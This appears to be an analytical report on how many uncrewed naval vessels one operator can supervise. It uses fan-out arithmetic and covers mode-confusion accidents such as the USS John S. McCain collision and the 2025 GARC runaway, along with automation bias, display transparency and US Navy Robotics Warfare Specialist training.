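Extra ships also made the work harder in other simulator studies. In two exercises reported by Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) in *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, gamers and navigators had a higher workload with three ships than with one. Display design affected how well the navigators understood the situation, and some designs were especially hard for novices. The number of ships one person can handle therefore depends partly on display design.

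*EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* recorded operators' brain activity with scalp electrodes and assessed their workload with a questionnaire. Across nine experiments, stress changed significantly when operators had to supervise more ships and when the ships met harsh weather. Talking to other ships by radio made no significant difference. Higher stress does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, so these findings support the Trondheim results only indirectly.

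*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* concludes that human difficulties, including the limits of perception, could remain even in a system whose parts are assumed to be reliable. In the study, six people supervised simulated cargo ships from a station that the researchers built on a full ship's bridge system.

None of these studies establishes a maximum number of vessels that one operator can supervise. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden University, notes the lack of research on the question. Its experiment included up to six vessels, but had only 13 participants across three groups.

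### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vessels one operator can supervise at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea for robots in the early 2000s, and Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vessel can work acceptably before it needs the operator again. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. Waiting time covers the delays in between, such as the time a picture takes to load.

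Suppose each USV on a patrol can run unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of the operator's attention. With no waiting, fan-out is 120 ÷ 40 + 1, or four. After dealing with one vessel, the operator has time for three others before the first needs attention again.

If the link slows to 100 kbit/s, a 500-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to arrive, compared with one second at 4 Mbit/s. Fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 80 + 1, or 2.5, so the same operator using the same software can supervise only two vessels.

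A poor link lengthens the interaction as well. The operator may have to work out a boat's movement from two blurred stills instead of a few seconds of video, repeat an order that did not arrive, or check whether the vessel has obeyed. If this adds 20 seconds, fan-out drops to 2.2. If the software also asks for help twice as often, perhaps because the patrol has reached a fishing ground, one operator can manage only one vessel:

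| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out | Whole vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good link | 120 s | 40 s | 0 s | 4 | 4 |
| Pictures arrive slowly | 120 s | 40 s | 40 s | 2.5 | 2 |
| Pictures are also poor | 120 s | 60 s | 40 s | 2.2 | 2 |
| Software also needs more help | 60 s | 60 s | 40 s | 1.6 | 1 |

The formula assumes that the operator cannot do anything useful while waiting. In practice, an operator might turn to a second vessel while a picture from the first loads. This recovers some of the lost time but lengthens the interaction with the first vessel, because the operator has to recall its situation on returning.

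In another respect, the formula gives too high a number. With four vessels and a good link, the operator is busy for all 160 seconds of every cycle, which works only if the vessels need attention one at a time. If each needs attention a quarter of the time but at random moments, then while the operator attends to one, there is a 58% chance at any instant that at least one of the other three needs attention too. With two vessels, the chance is 25%. A vessel that needs attention while the operator is busy has to wait, and the formula's waiting term then reduces the fan-out.

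Some events also make every vessel need the operator's attention at once. If ten USVs regain contact after a satellite outage and the operator takes 40 seconds to review each one, the last waits six minutes. At ten knots, it travels a nautical mile in that time.

Fan-out also relies on averages, which don't account for deadlines. An operator halfway through a 40-second task with one vessel cannot finish it in time to help another that is 20 seconds from a collision. The operator has to notice the second vessel's alarm, judge that it is more urgent and drop the first task. Fan-out is therefore best treated as an upper limit for routine work, and a navy that expects emergencies should plan for fewer vessels per operator.

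### One operator, many vessels

Developers and navies often have much larger numbers in mind. According to NextGen Defense, Leidos and the software company Havoc are combining their products so that one operator can coordinate and control many air, surface and underwater craft, even over degraded links. They are starting with the Sea Archer, a USV that can reach 40 knots. At that speed it covers more than 400 metres in 20 seconds. The companies plan a joint demonstration, but the article includes no test results.

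Holloway (2025), in *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, describes a US Navy trial of Vesuvius Spiral 2, a command-and-control system from the Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic. During the trial, from 16 to 24 April 2025, staff of the US 6th Fleet in Naples, Italy, used the system to control uncrewed craft at a Portuguese naval test site near Troia, about 2,000 kilometres away. Engineers also tested software that recognises targets automatically.

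Holloway, who works in the center's public affairs office, writes that the system validated "the ability for a single operator to manage multiple, unmanned platforms". Eric Stephenson, the team's lead systems engineer, called such control of air, surface and underwater vehicles a "force multiplier". But Holloway does not report how many craft one person controlled, how often that person had to intervene or what mistakes occurred. She also gives no figures for delay, workload or link quality, although the trial aimed in part to demonstrate the quality of the data the craft sent back.

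The trial is good evidence that one control system can reach different kinds of craft from another country, but it provides little evidence about fan-out, because "manage" could mean anything from assigning a route once an hour to approving every turn. Engineers may also have been at the test site to fix problems that an operator at war would have to handle alone. Holloway reports that the team planned to use Vesuvius next in Poland to train Army personnel.

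Civilian operators in Norway have moved more cautiously. In November 2024, Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen launched a project to supervise ships from a shore centre run by Massterly. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the centre gained approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel, and in October to operate two per operator. In February 2026 it began a trial with three: the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two smaller vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*.

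Crews were still aboard during that trial, and only one person from the bridge team had moved ashore. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who supervised the first shift, said that good tools help but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work." A crew can warn the operator about a problem or deal with it directly, so the trial tested a far easier job than supervising three empty vessels. Judging by the project's name, Chief-to-Shore, the work may also have involved a chief engineer's duties more than steering.

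As of 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. They add that most remote operation centres still assign one operator to each vessel. The later trials in Norway do not clearly provide such a demonstration, because people remained aboard.

The larger numbers may still be achievable for some missions. An operator can tell ten boats to spread out along a line with a single order, and the software can divide up the work. Ten boats crossing an empty ocean might need almost no attention for hours, but they would need far more in a fishing ground, where the operator might have to help each one with a different contact.

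By this formula, one operator can supervise ten vessels that each need 40 seconds of attention only if the software can run each vessel unaided for at least 360 seconds. If a poor link adds 40 seconds of waiting each time, the figure rises to 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. A navy could check this in a trial by recording how often each vessel signals for help, how often it should have done so but did not, and how long the operator takes each time.

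## Wrong commands, hidden modes and misplaced trust

An operator with a fast link, a single vessel and plenty of time can still send the wrong command, and a good link will deliver it. An operator can also send a sensible command that has no effect because of the vessel's control mode. Both kinds of mistake have caused naval accidents. The public evidence is much better for crewed ships than for USVs, because official investigators have published their findings on accidents involving crewed ships.

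### The runaway boat at Channel Islands Harbor

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support boats were towing GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor in California to test the software that steers them. L3Harris and Anduril had each supplied a version. The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme due to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by that August. *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's efforts to use AI in war, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

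The GARCs left the dock with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. A safety lock was meant to keep it off until they were well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on one boat, which ran L3Harris's software. The boat's autonomy mode came on, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it.

The GARC lurched forward and sped away with the line still attached. It alternately accelerated and slowed, then began to swing from side to side in front of the towboat. The towboat's captain could not control it. Its movements capsized the towboat and threw him into the water, and the GARC then turned and sped back towards the towboat. The captain of another towboat steered between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked him up. The episode lasted about three minutes, and he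 escaped serious injury.

The 80-metre rule probably explains how the incident began. A boat that pulls away from something it is tied to drags that thing along. The gap stops growing once the line is tight, but the software keeps trying to widen it. The rule does not explain why the GARC turned back, since that brought it closer to the towboat. Manson writes that the reason remains unclear.

A spokesperson for the Navy's information warfare systems command said the accident happened at 3:28 p.m. and that the craft had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The systems command did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible, and declined to confirm that the craft was a GARC.

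The two accounts are compatible, but neither fully explains why the boat moved. Releasing a lock does not order a boat to move, so something else must have switched on the autonomy mode and put the engine in gear. It could have been an earlier request that the lock had been holding back. The boat received the message and acted on it, and neither account mentions a link failure.

### A button, a display or a better-drilled crew

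Manson reports that after the accident, the boats received a physical button to block such accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The button is an interlock, a device that prevents an action unless a condition is met. It looks like the best of the remedies for this accident because it works even if nobody notices the mistake.

The case for training the dock operator is weaker. Manson calls the error a "fat-finger mistake", and practised people make those too. Suppose an operator releases the wrong lock once in 1,000 tows. If training halved that rate, there would still be one runaway in 2,000 tows. Without the extra training, a button that crews forget to set once in 100 tows would reduce runaways to one in 100,000 tows, if the two mistakes are independent. They may not be, because rushing makes both more likely, and Replicator was less than two months from its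 deadline.

If someone has to release the button by hand, a support boat must come alongside each GARC at sea, which is awkward in waves and slow with a large group. Crews under pressure may start releasing the buttons at the pier instead, leaving the GARCs without that protection during the tow.

The mode display would have done little to help the towboat's captain, who learned of the mode change when the GARC lurched. Disabling the release command on the dock operator's screen for any boat marked as under tow could have helped more. A confirmation prompt is a weaker safeguard, because people who see it every day learn to click through it.

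Training is more likely to help in the minutes after the mistake. The other two captains reacted quickly, and drills could make that response more dependable. But the captain of the first towboat needed equipment to respond with, such as a quick-release hook on the towline or a handheld control that stops the GARC's engine. Neither is among the fixes that Manson reports.

### A stalled boat and a moving one

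A few weeks later, in July 2025, one uncrewed boat ran into another during a separate Navy test off California. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and verified them through two sources, the terrain and the marking GARC-096. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a motionless grey boat from the grey boat's starboard side at high speed. The black boat hits a wave, leaves the water, strikes the grey boat and rides over its foredeck, then appears to carry on. The grey boat looks like a Corsair and the black one like a GARC.

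The video does not show why the Corsair had stopped, who or what was steering the GARC, or whether the GARC's sensors had detected anything ahead. Public accounts of the causes come from people whom Reuters does not name. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters story published in Dawn, reports that the Corsair stalled unexpectedly and that officials were trying to fix a software glitch when the GARC hit it. One person with direct knowledge attributed both this accident and the one in June to software failures combined with human error, and mentioned breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

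The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. The pause may mean officials suspected L3Harris's software, but Reuters does not report whose software either boat was running in July. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

Whether the incident could have been prevented therefore depends on its cause. If the GARC's software failed to detect the Corsair, no display or drill ashore would have fixed the fault, though an operator might have stopped the boat in time. A GARC at 35 knots covers 500 metres in 28 seconds, not much longer than the 20 seconds that was too short for some supervisors in the Trondheim simulator.

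An interlock could act faster, for example by automatically stopping every other boat within 500 metres when one boat on a test range stalls. But this would depend on messages between boats from rival companies, and communication between systems is what reportedly broke down. Training might have helped if everyone was busy with the glitch. A test team can assign one person only to watch the moving boats, which takes little extra effort. Nobody has reported whether the July team did this.

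### The destroyer that had not lost its steering

The best evidence on confusion about control comes from a crewed ship. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The US Navy and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, each investigated.

At 5:19 a.m. the captain noticed that the helmsman was having trouble managing both steering and speed. He ordered a second sailor, at the next station along the console, to take over speed control. During the change someone also transferred steering to that station, and neither sailor realised. The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. But steering "was never physically lost", according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

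The transfer also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left. The throttles for the two propellers had meanwhile become unlinked. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the second sailor slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship harder to the left, towards the tanker.

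A ProPublica investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues gives the times of the last minutes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at a backup station in the stern take control, and a sailor on the bridge takes it back seconds later |
| 5:23:27 | The stern station regains control |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide |

The sailor on the bridge took control back by pressing a large red button. The button gave control to whichever station pressed it, though many of the crew believed it sent control to the stern. The stern station's controls were already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder swung hard left when that station took over, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The same thing could happen on a USV if a supervisor takes over while the joystick is off centre. The control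 station can prevent this by blocking the takeover until the joystick matches the vessel's current rudder angle.

### Three remedies for one collision

The McCain's crew suffered from mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which control mode a machine is in. They believed the helm still had steering control when another station had it. The NTSB's findings support a case for each of the three remedies.

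The evidence for training is strong. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) lists the Navy's poor oversight, and the insufficient training that resulted, first in the probable cause. The chief petty officer who had to train the helmsmen had himself received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction. The second sailor was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. One of the 27 findings, all reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that the crew would likely have avoided the collision by pressing the override button on the bridge as soon as steering seemed to fail. A crew that had practised this would have had more than three minutes to do it.

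The evidence for a better interface is nearly as strong. Each sailor's screen showed which station had control, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than 12-point type. According to the NTSB report, as quoted by Task & Purpose, the second sailor could not feel the two throttle settings diverge on the touch screen. With physical levers, the sailor could have seen and felt the difference. The NTSB concluded that the touch screen's design made the crew's errors more likely.

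An interlock would have acted earliest, and the ship already had one. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved to another station only after sailors at both stations pressed a button. But the captain had switched to a backup mode, which let one station take the steering alone. Navies have good reason to want such a mode, because if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors elsewhere must be able to take control without waiting for someone there to agree.

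If the interlock had been on, the steering would probably have stayed at the helm and the other remedies would not have been needed. But a crew could switch the interlock off without knowing it, so training and the interface still mattered. The NTSB's recommendations covered all three. It asked the Navy to keep destroyers in the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, to apply established design principles when it modernised the controls, and to make helmsmen demonstrate that they could transfer steering between stations. The Navy planned to fit physical throttles and simpler screens on new destroyers and on 32 existing ones.

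The summary of the Navy's first public report, in October 2017, lists the crew's loss of awareness, breaches of the navigation rules and poor knowledge of the controls, but not the design of the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that human error causes 89–96% of collisions. The McCain collision would count towards that figure, although the NTSB found that the screen had helped to cause the crew's errors. A navy that treats such percentages as the share of collisions that training can prevent will overestimate that share.

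### When the vessel does not respond

New Zealand lost a naval ship to a simpler form of the same confusion. On 5 October 2024 the survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was heading at 6 knots towards a reef off Samoa, about half a nautical mile away, according to Daily Cargo News' *Final sinking report finds additional causes* (2025). The crew tried to turn to starboard, but the ship was on autopilot and kept going straight. Not realising the autopilot was on, they concluded that the thrusters, which steer the ship, had failed, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024).

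A ship moving at 6 knots covers half a nautical mile in five minutes. Standard procedure for a thruster failure should have prompted the crew to check whether the ship was under manual control, but nobody checked. The ship continued for about 635 metres and grounded several times before someone disengaged the autopilot at 6:27 p.m., according to gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight*. The 75 people aboard abandoned ship, and it sank the next day.

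The Manawanui might have been saved if its autopilot had disengaged when someone moved the thruster controls firmly, as a car's cruise control switches off when the driver touches the brake. But if any movement of a control takes command of a vessel, someone could take command accidentally by bumping a joystick with an elbow. Control of the McCain's steering was transferred too easily, while the Manawanui's manual controls had no effect until someone pressed the right button. A careless fix for one of these problems can cause the other. Requiring a deliberate movement, such as pushing the joystick past halfway for a full second, is a reasonable compromise.

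Remote operators have a harder problem than either crew had. The sailors on the Manawanui considered a mechanical failure and did not notice that the autopilot was on. An operator whose USV does not turn also has to consider a slow link, a broken link, and another station in control. All of these look the same at first, and the operator cannot feel the engine or walk to the stern to check the rudder.

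The vessel can reply to every command, including those it does not carry out. A reply such as "turn refused, autonomy mode on, control held by shore station" fits easily in a single packet and rules out most other explanations. If no reply arrives, the link is the most likely cause. The screen can always show the mode, the controlling station and how old that information is, because a mode report from 40 seconds ago may no longer be true.

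Operators also need the habit of checking the mode and which station has control. The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a near miss in which helmsmen changed over without verifying which station controlled the engines and steering. Their ship turned towards an oncoming tug and its tow, and the navigator noticed when the tug was about 1,400 yards away. The vessels passed about 800 yards apart. USV operators also change watch, and they can read the mode and controlling station aloud at each change in a few seconds.

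### Too little trust and too much

The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, chose the backup mode because he distrusted the normal one. The navigation system had raised 63 alerts in the first three weeks of August 2017. Most were about steering, and most were quickly fixed. At about 4:35 a.m. on the day of the collision, the system raised another false alarm, and Sanchez ordered the helmsman to switch to backup.

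Sanchez was right to doubt the alarms, but his distrust of the rest of the normal mode was unwarranted, at least for the safeguard on steering transfers. It was hard for him to know better, though, because the Navy's manual lacked details on some manoeuvres, the copy aboard was three years out of date, and nobody had clearly communicated the system's known weaknesses to the ships, as Navy investigators later found. Two other captains in Japan had told him that they too found the automated functions too complex for crowded waters. Urging him to trust the system would have been poor advice, but fixing the false alarms and explaining what the backup mode removed would have given him a reason to trust it.

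USV operators could easily repeat this pattern. If collision-avoidance software keeps stopping a boat for gulls, its operator will start switching the software off in busy water, where the boat needs it most. Crews who don't trust the lost-link behaviour may set the timeout so long that the behaviour hardly ever starts.

Automation bias is the opposite error, a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. None of these accidents clearly shows it. It may have played a part in July 2025 if someone was watching the GARC and assumed it would avoid the Corsair, but there is no public evidence of this. The laboratory evidence is stronger. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that required them to notice changes on a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out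 the changes. When the aid missed one, its users responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people working without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, users followed it in about 65% of cases, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

These were students, so the percentages may not carry over to a destroyer's trained crew. The mechanism probably does, because checking an aid that is usually right seems like wasted effort. In the earlier patrol example, an operator who has seen the software label 50 fishing boats correctly is likely to look less carefully at the 51st. Writing in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* from the point of view of a destroyer's second-in-command, John Babick says sailors should trust onboard AI enough to use it, "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves". Training and screen design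 are separate ways to address excessive trust.

### Displays of intentions and confidence

Engineers call a system transparent if it shows people what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal as a "glass box" that presents its decisions, the reasons for them and the alternatives. For example, a USV's control screen could show a line for the route planned over the next five minutes, a note that the vessel is turning to give way to a ferry, and a confidence score for the software's identification of the object as a ferry.

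A planned route takes little data to send. Ten points at eight bytes each come to 80 bytes, which a modem carrying 1,000 bits a second could send in under a second, so even a UUV that cannot send a picture can report its planned route. A towboat captain who saw a route out of the harbour appear for a GARC that previously had none would have had at least a moment's warning.

Experiments have mostly found that transparency improves decisions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado and colleagues had 30 people choose between plans that a software agent proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Some screens showed only the plans, others added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also included its projections and uncertainty. People made better choices with the fuller screens and did not take significantly longer or report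 a higher workload.

Showing people how confident a decision aid is can also help them reject bad advice. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested this in a simulator with 30 instructor pilots, using an aid that advised them on how to handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Pilots in the second group stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their actions when the aid had been wrong.

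More information has slowed people down in other tests. In *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (2014), Tove Helldin and colleagues asked fighter pilots to identify objects using three displays. The simplest described the object in text, the second added the software's suggested classification, and the third also showed the sensor values behind that suggestion and their uncertainty. The pilots took significantly longer with the second and third displays. They made the most correct decisions with the third and trusted it most, but reported a slightly higher workload.

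Whether this trade is worth making depends on the time available and the number of vessels. An operator deciding whether to investigate a fishing boat several miles away can spend ten more seconds to gain accuracy. An operator with only 20 seconds to prevent a collision would use half of that time. In the earlier fan-out example, spending 50 seconds on each vessel instead of 40 would cut the number that one operator can supervise from four to three.

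Confidence figures also lead people to check less where confidence is high. Suppose the software labels 200 contacts in a day and gets 20 wrong. It marks 40 labels as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. An operator who checks only the doubtful labels does a fifth of the work and can catch three-quarters of the errors. The other five errors are among the 160 labels shown as reliable, and the operator is less likely to find them than if the screen had shown no confidence figures. A navy can limit this by having operators check a few of the confident labels at random, which would also show whether the software is right as often as its figures imply.

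Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive display that uses software to estimate how busy the operator is and select what to explain and when. This could spare an overloaded operator from reading a long explanation during an emergency. But changing the layout at such a moment could add to the confusion the display is meant to prevent, since the operator may look for the mode indicator and find something else in its place. A cautious version would keep the mode, the controlling station and the planned route in fixed positions and adapt only the explanations around them.

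## What crews are taught and what they need to know

A clear mode display helps only an operator who knows what each mode means and what to do in it. In the US Navy, that operator is increasingly a Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW), an enlisted occupation the Navy created in February 2024. Specialists work on robotic systems in the air, on land, and on and under water, so a sailor who steers a GARC in one tour may fly a drone in the next.

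Before 2024, sailors from many occupations did this work, sometimes with little preparation. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg tested an early USV in 2003, a personnel clerk became its remote operator because he was the best video-game player on board. Hatch and Miller (2007), who describe this case in *Unmanned Vehicles Systems; Unmanned Vehicle Tactical Memorandum (TM 3-22-5-SW)*, also found that contractors closely supported the sailors who used uncrewed craft, and that adding such craft did not by itself reduce manpower costs.

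### How the Navy selects specialists

Most specialists so far have transferred from other Navy jobs. Sailors from pay grade E-4, the most junior petty officers, up to E-9 can apply if they are US citizens and have a security clearance, according to the U.S. Navy. They need a combined score of at least 222 on four aptitude tests, such as arithmetic, mathematics, electronics and general science, which is moderately above the average of about 200.

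Applicants also need one of seven codes showing that they are qualified on robotic systems. Halldale's *Insights on US Navy’s New Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* lists three codes for UUVs, two for aircraft, and two for a mixture of air, surface and ground systems. *New Navy Robotics Job Aimed at Getting Specialized Sailors to Work* (2024) reports that the first cohort had trained on the Kingfish, a minehunting UUV, and four types of aerial drone. The occupation therefore probably began with more experience of aircraft and UUVs than of surface vessels, which have to share the water with ferries and fishing boats.

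### Courses for new recruits

The U.S. Navy said the first Robotics Warfare Specialist recruit was due at boot camp in January 2025. The career path in its *NEOCS Package for the Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* allows about nine months for entry training. Recruits spend ten weeks at boot camp, then attend an "A" school, which teaches the basics of an occupation, and a "C" school, which teaches a particular system. That leaves roughly 29 weeks for the two schools, but the package lists the "A" school's length as "TBD".

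The Robotics Warfare rating began without its own "A" school. According to the U.S. Navy's *Establishment of Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating Fact Sheet* (2024), recruits attend the electronics technician school and then take a platform course. The Navy expected to have a dedicated school ready by fiscal year 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robotics Training and Competition Validation*, from early 2025, gives October 2026, the first month of fiscal year 2027. It is unclear whether the school opened on time. Recruits who take the older route learn to repair electronics first, so they have to learn to supervise a vessel in the platform course or at their first unit.

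Much of the learning happens in that unit. Under the career path, sailors earn their operator and maintainer qualifications during their four-year first sea tour. Even experienced transfers may have to learn to operate a vessel there. Christian Butler, a chief petty officer in the GARC squadron, had been a technician and not necessarily an operator, according to Sanders's *Where Robots Dare* (2025).

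A Navy spokesperson told Halldale in March 2024 that Navy personnel taught most courses and that contractors taught only relatively new platforms. Contractors may therefore teach many of the USV courses, since many of the boats, such as the Corsair, are new. Contractors know a new boat best, but they may have less reason to emphasize its weaknesses than a sailor who has had to recover one.

### Numbers and postings

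The occupation had more people than authorised posts by July 2026, according to the U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2026), a staffing table. Part of the improvement came from a lower target, as a comparison with the U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2025) shows:

| | 5 December 2025 | 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All specialists | 396 | 461 |
| Posts authorised for fiscal 2026 | 514 | 452 |
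| E-1 to E-3 | 28 | 54 |
| E-4 | 11 | 16 |
| E-4 posts authorised for fiscal 2026 | 85 | 48 |
| E-5 | 96 | 134 |
| E-6 to E-9 | 261 | 257 |

The July total was 102% of the new target and 90% of the old one. The U.S. Navy had already lowered the target by March 2026, when it counted 428 specialists. It plans 502 posts for fiscal 2027.

In July, more than half of the specialists were E-6 or above, while the Navy had filled only a third of its E-4 posts. This is expected in an occupation built from transfers, and it gives the Navy many experienced supervisors but few junior petty officers. The gap may close as the 54 most junior sailors advance. Only one of them held a sea or shore post in July, so most of the others were probably still in training.

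A shortage of specialists ashore could slow that training. In July, there were 274 specialists for 245 posts at sea, but only 120 for 166 posts ashore. Many instructors serve ashore, and a new school needs instructors before it can take more students.

The career path in the establishment package lists helicopter squadrons, uncrewed patrol aircraft squadrons, bomb disposal units and special warfare units as places to serve. It does not list a USV squadron, although specialists serve in Squadron 3.

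### How officers prepare

The Navy decided in 2024 not to create an officer specialty in robotics. Robotics specialists who want a commission have the same options as other sailors and may have to leave the field when they get one. The lieutenants who command the small-boat divisions therefore come from other communities.

Future officers have begun to see the equipment earlier. The U.S. Naval Academy's *USNA Integrates Robotics & Autonomous Systems for Summer Training* (2026) reports that midshipmen used the academy's patrol craft as motherships that summer and launched robotic systems from them for the first time. The training introduces them to the machines, but one summer is unlikely to prepare someone to decide whether a USV should continue its mission after six hours without contact.

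The US Army is trying a different approach with warrant officers, who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers and usually stay in one technical field. Ten of them graduated as Robotics Technician Integrators in October 2026. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the course as a pilot programme that the rest of the Army is watching. These specialists can advise a commander for years. A Navy lieutenant may move to an ordinary ship after one tour, so senior enlisted specialists have to provide that continuity.

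### The new development center

On 24 September 2026 the Navy founded the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center at Little Creek, Virginia. According to Seapower's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026), a Navy press release, the center focuses on how the fleet uses robotic systems, while a separate office manages buying and technical standards. The center will test systems in realistic conditions and send the results to developers.

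*US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy's new center will focus first on training sailors. Admiral Caudle gave the reason, saying, "A prototype is not combat power." A trained sailor has to be able to use a reliable system, supported by the right networks, maintenance and tactics.

Most of the center's products are still plans:

| Part of the training system | In place | Planned or undecided |
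|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Job description, task list, 461 sailors | 502 posts in fiscal 2027 |
| Entry courses | Electronics "A" school, then a platform course | Dedicated "A" school, due October 2026 |
| Officers | Summer training for midshipmen | No robotics specialty |
| Development center | Headquarters; commander, Rear Admiral Melvin Smith | Command structure, resources, full operation |
| Tactics | Practice within individual units | Doctrine and procedures from the center |
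| Certification | Qualifications within individual units | Advanced instruction to support certification |

The press release ties the new instruction to certifying and deploying "these advanced platforms". It does not make clear whether individual operators must also pass a test. This matters because a certified boat can still have a supervisor who has never taken control in an emergency.

The center may follow the model of the Navy's surface and mine warfare development center, founded in 2015, which trains officers as tactics instructors and sends them to teach crews. For robotics, enlisted specialists would be natural candidates for instructors because they are the most likely to stay in the field.

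### What the task list covers

The U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), the official task list for the occupation, gives about 160 tasks for sailors at E-4 and E-5. Nearly half are maintenance, including 11 that begin with "troubleshoot". About 20 are about operating the vehicle, and one of these is to pilot it. Counting tasks is a crude measure, since piloting may fill a whole watch and a calibration may take ten minutes. None of the tasks mentions the collision regulations, lost contact or taking control from the software.

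Platform courses may well teach all three. The list covers every kind of robot, and a rule about crossing ships is irrelevant to ground vehicles. But instructors and examiners build on such lists, so a skill missing from one may get less time.

The list also includes ten skills, starting with operation and control, critical thinking, and judgment and decision making. In the earlier version (U.S. Navy, 2024), critical thinking came first and operation and control came third. The skills have no scores, so the new order is only weak evidence that the Navy now considers operation and control more important. The 2026 job description also adds programming to the required knowledge.

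It is still uncertain how much each skill contributes to performance. Schrom, Sparks and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Naval Health Research Center, wrote that efforts were under way to identify the most relevant knowledge, skills and abilities. Carnegie Mellon University noted the same year that nobody yet had performance measures for the specialists' tasks. Without such measures, the Navy has difficulty telling whether one course produces better operators than another.

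### What crews got wrong in an assessment

Some direct evidence comes from UUV crews. Schrom and colleagues studied 65 operators in six platoons during a five-day assessment, in which the platoons planned and carried out missions around the clock. Some were Robotics Warfare Specialists and others came from older occupations. Their experience ranged from two weeks to ten years. Instructors recorded 25 errors:

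| Type of error | Number | Example of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the UUV | 11 | Launching or recovering it late |
| Planning | 10 | Entering the wrong waypoint, or ignoring the tide near shore |
| Analysing data afterwards | 3 | Labelling an object incorrectly |
| Safety | 1 | – |

One platoon made no errors and another made ten. The tasks varied a little with weather and timing, but the gap suggests that crews with the same kind of equipment can perform very differently.

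The researchers also gave the operators three short tests of attention control, the ability to concentrate on what matters and ignore distractions. In one test, they named the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. Platoons with higher scores made fewer errors in analysing data (r = −0.81), and Schrom and colleagues suggest adding such a test to the Navy's selection process.

That would be premature, because the correlation rests on three errors across six platoons, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.98 almost to zero. The correlation was weaker for individuals, at −0.34, and the researchers did not know who had made each error, so they counted it against everyone in the platoon who was awake at the time. When the researchers accounted for differences between platoons in their statistical model, attention control no longer had a significant effect.

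The error counts are more useful for deciding what to teach. Planning and operating accounted for 21 of the 25 errors, and several of the examples involve navigation and timing, which a sailor can learn.

### Six competences and their tests

The documented tasks, together with the accidents and experiments already described, suggest six things that a USV operator has to be able to do. An assessor can observe each of them:

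| Competence | Closest official task | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Seamanship and collision rules | Pilot the vehicle; validate charts | Shown five encounters on the vessel's own display, the sailor names the vessel that must give way and orders a manoeuvre that keeps the required distance. |
| The software's limits | Configure autonomy software; assess operating constraints | Before a run, the sailor marks which of ten situations the software will handle badly. The assessor compares the answers with what happens. |
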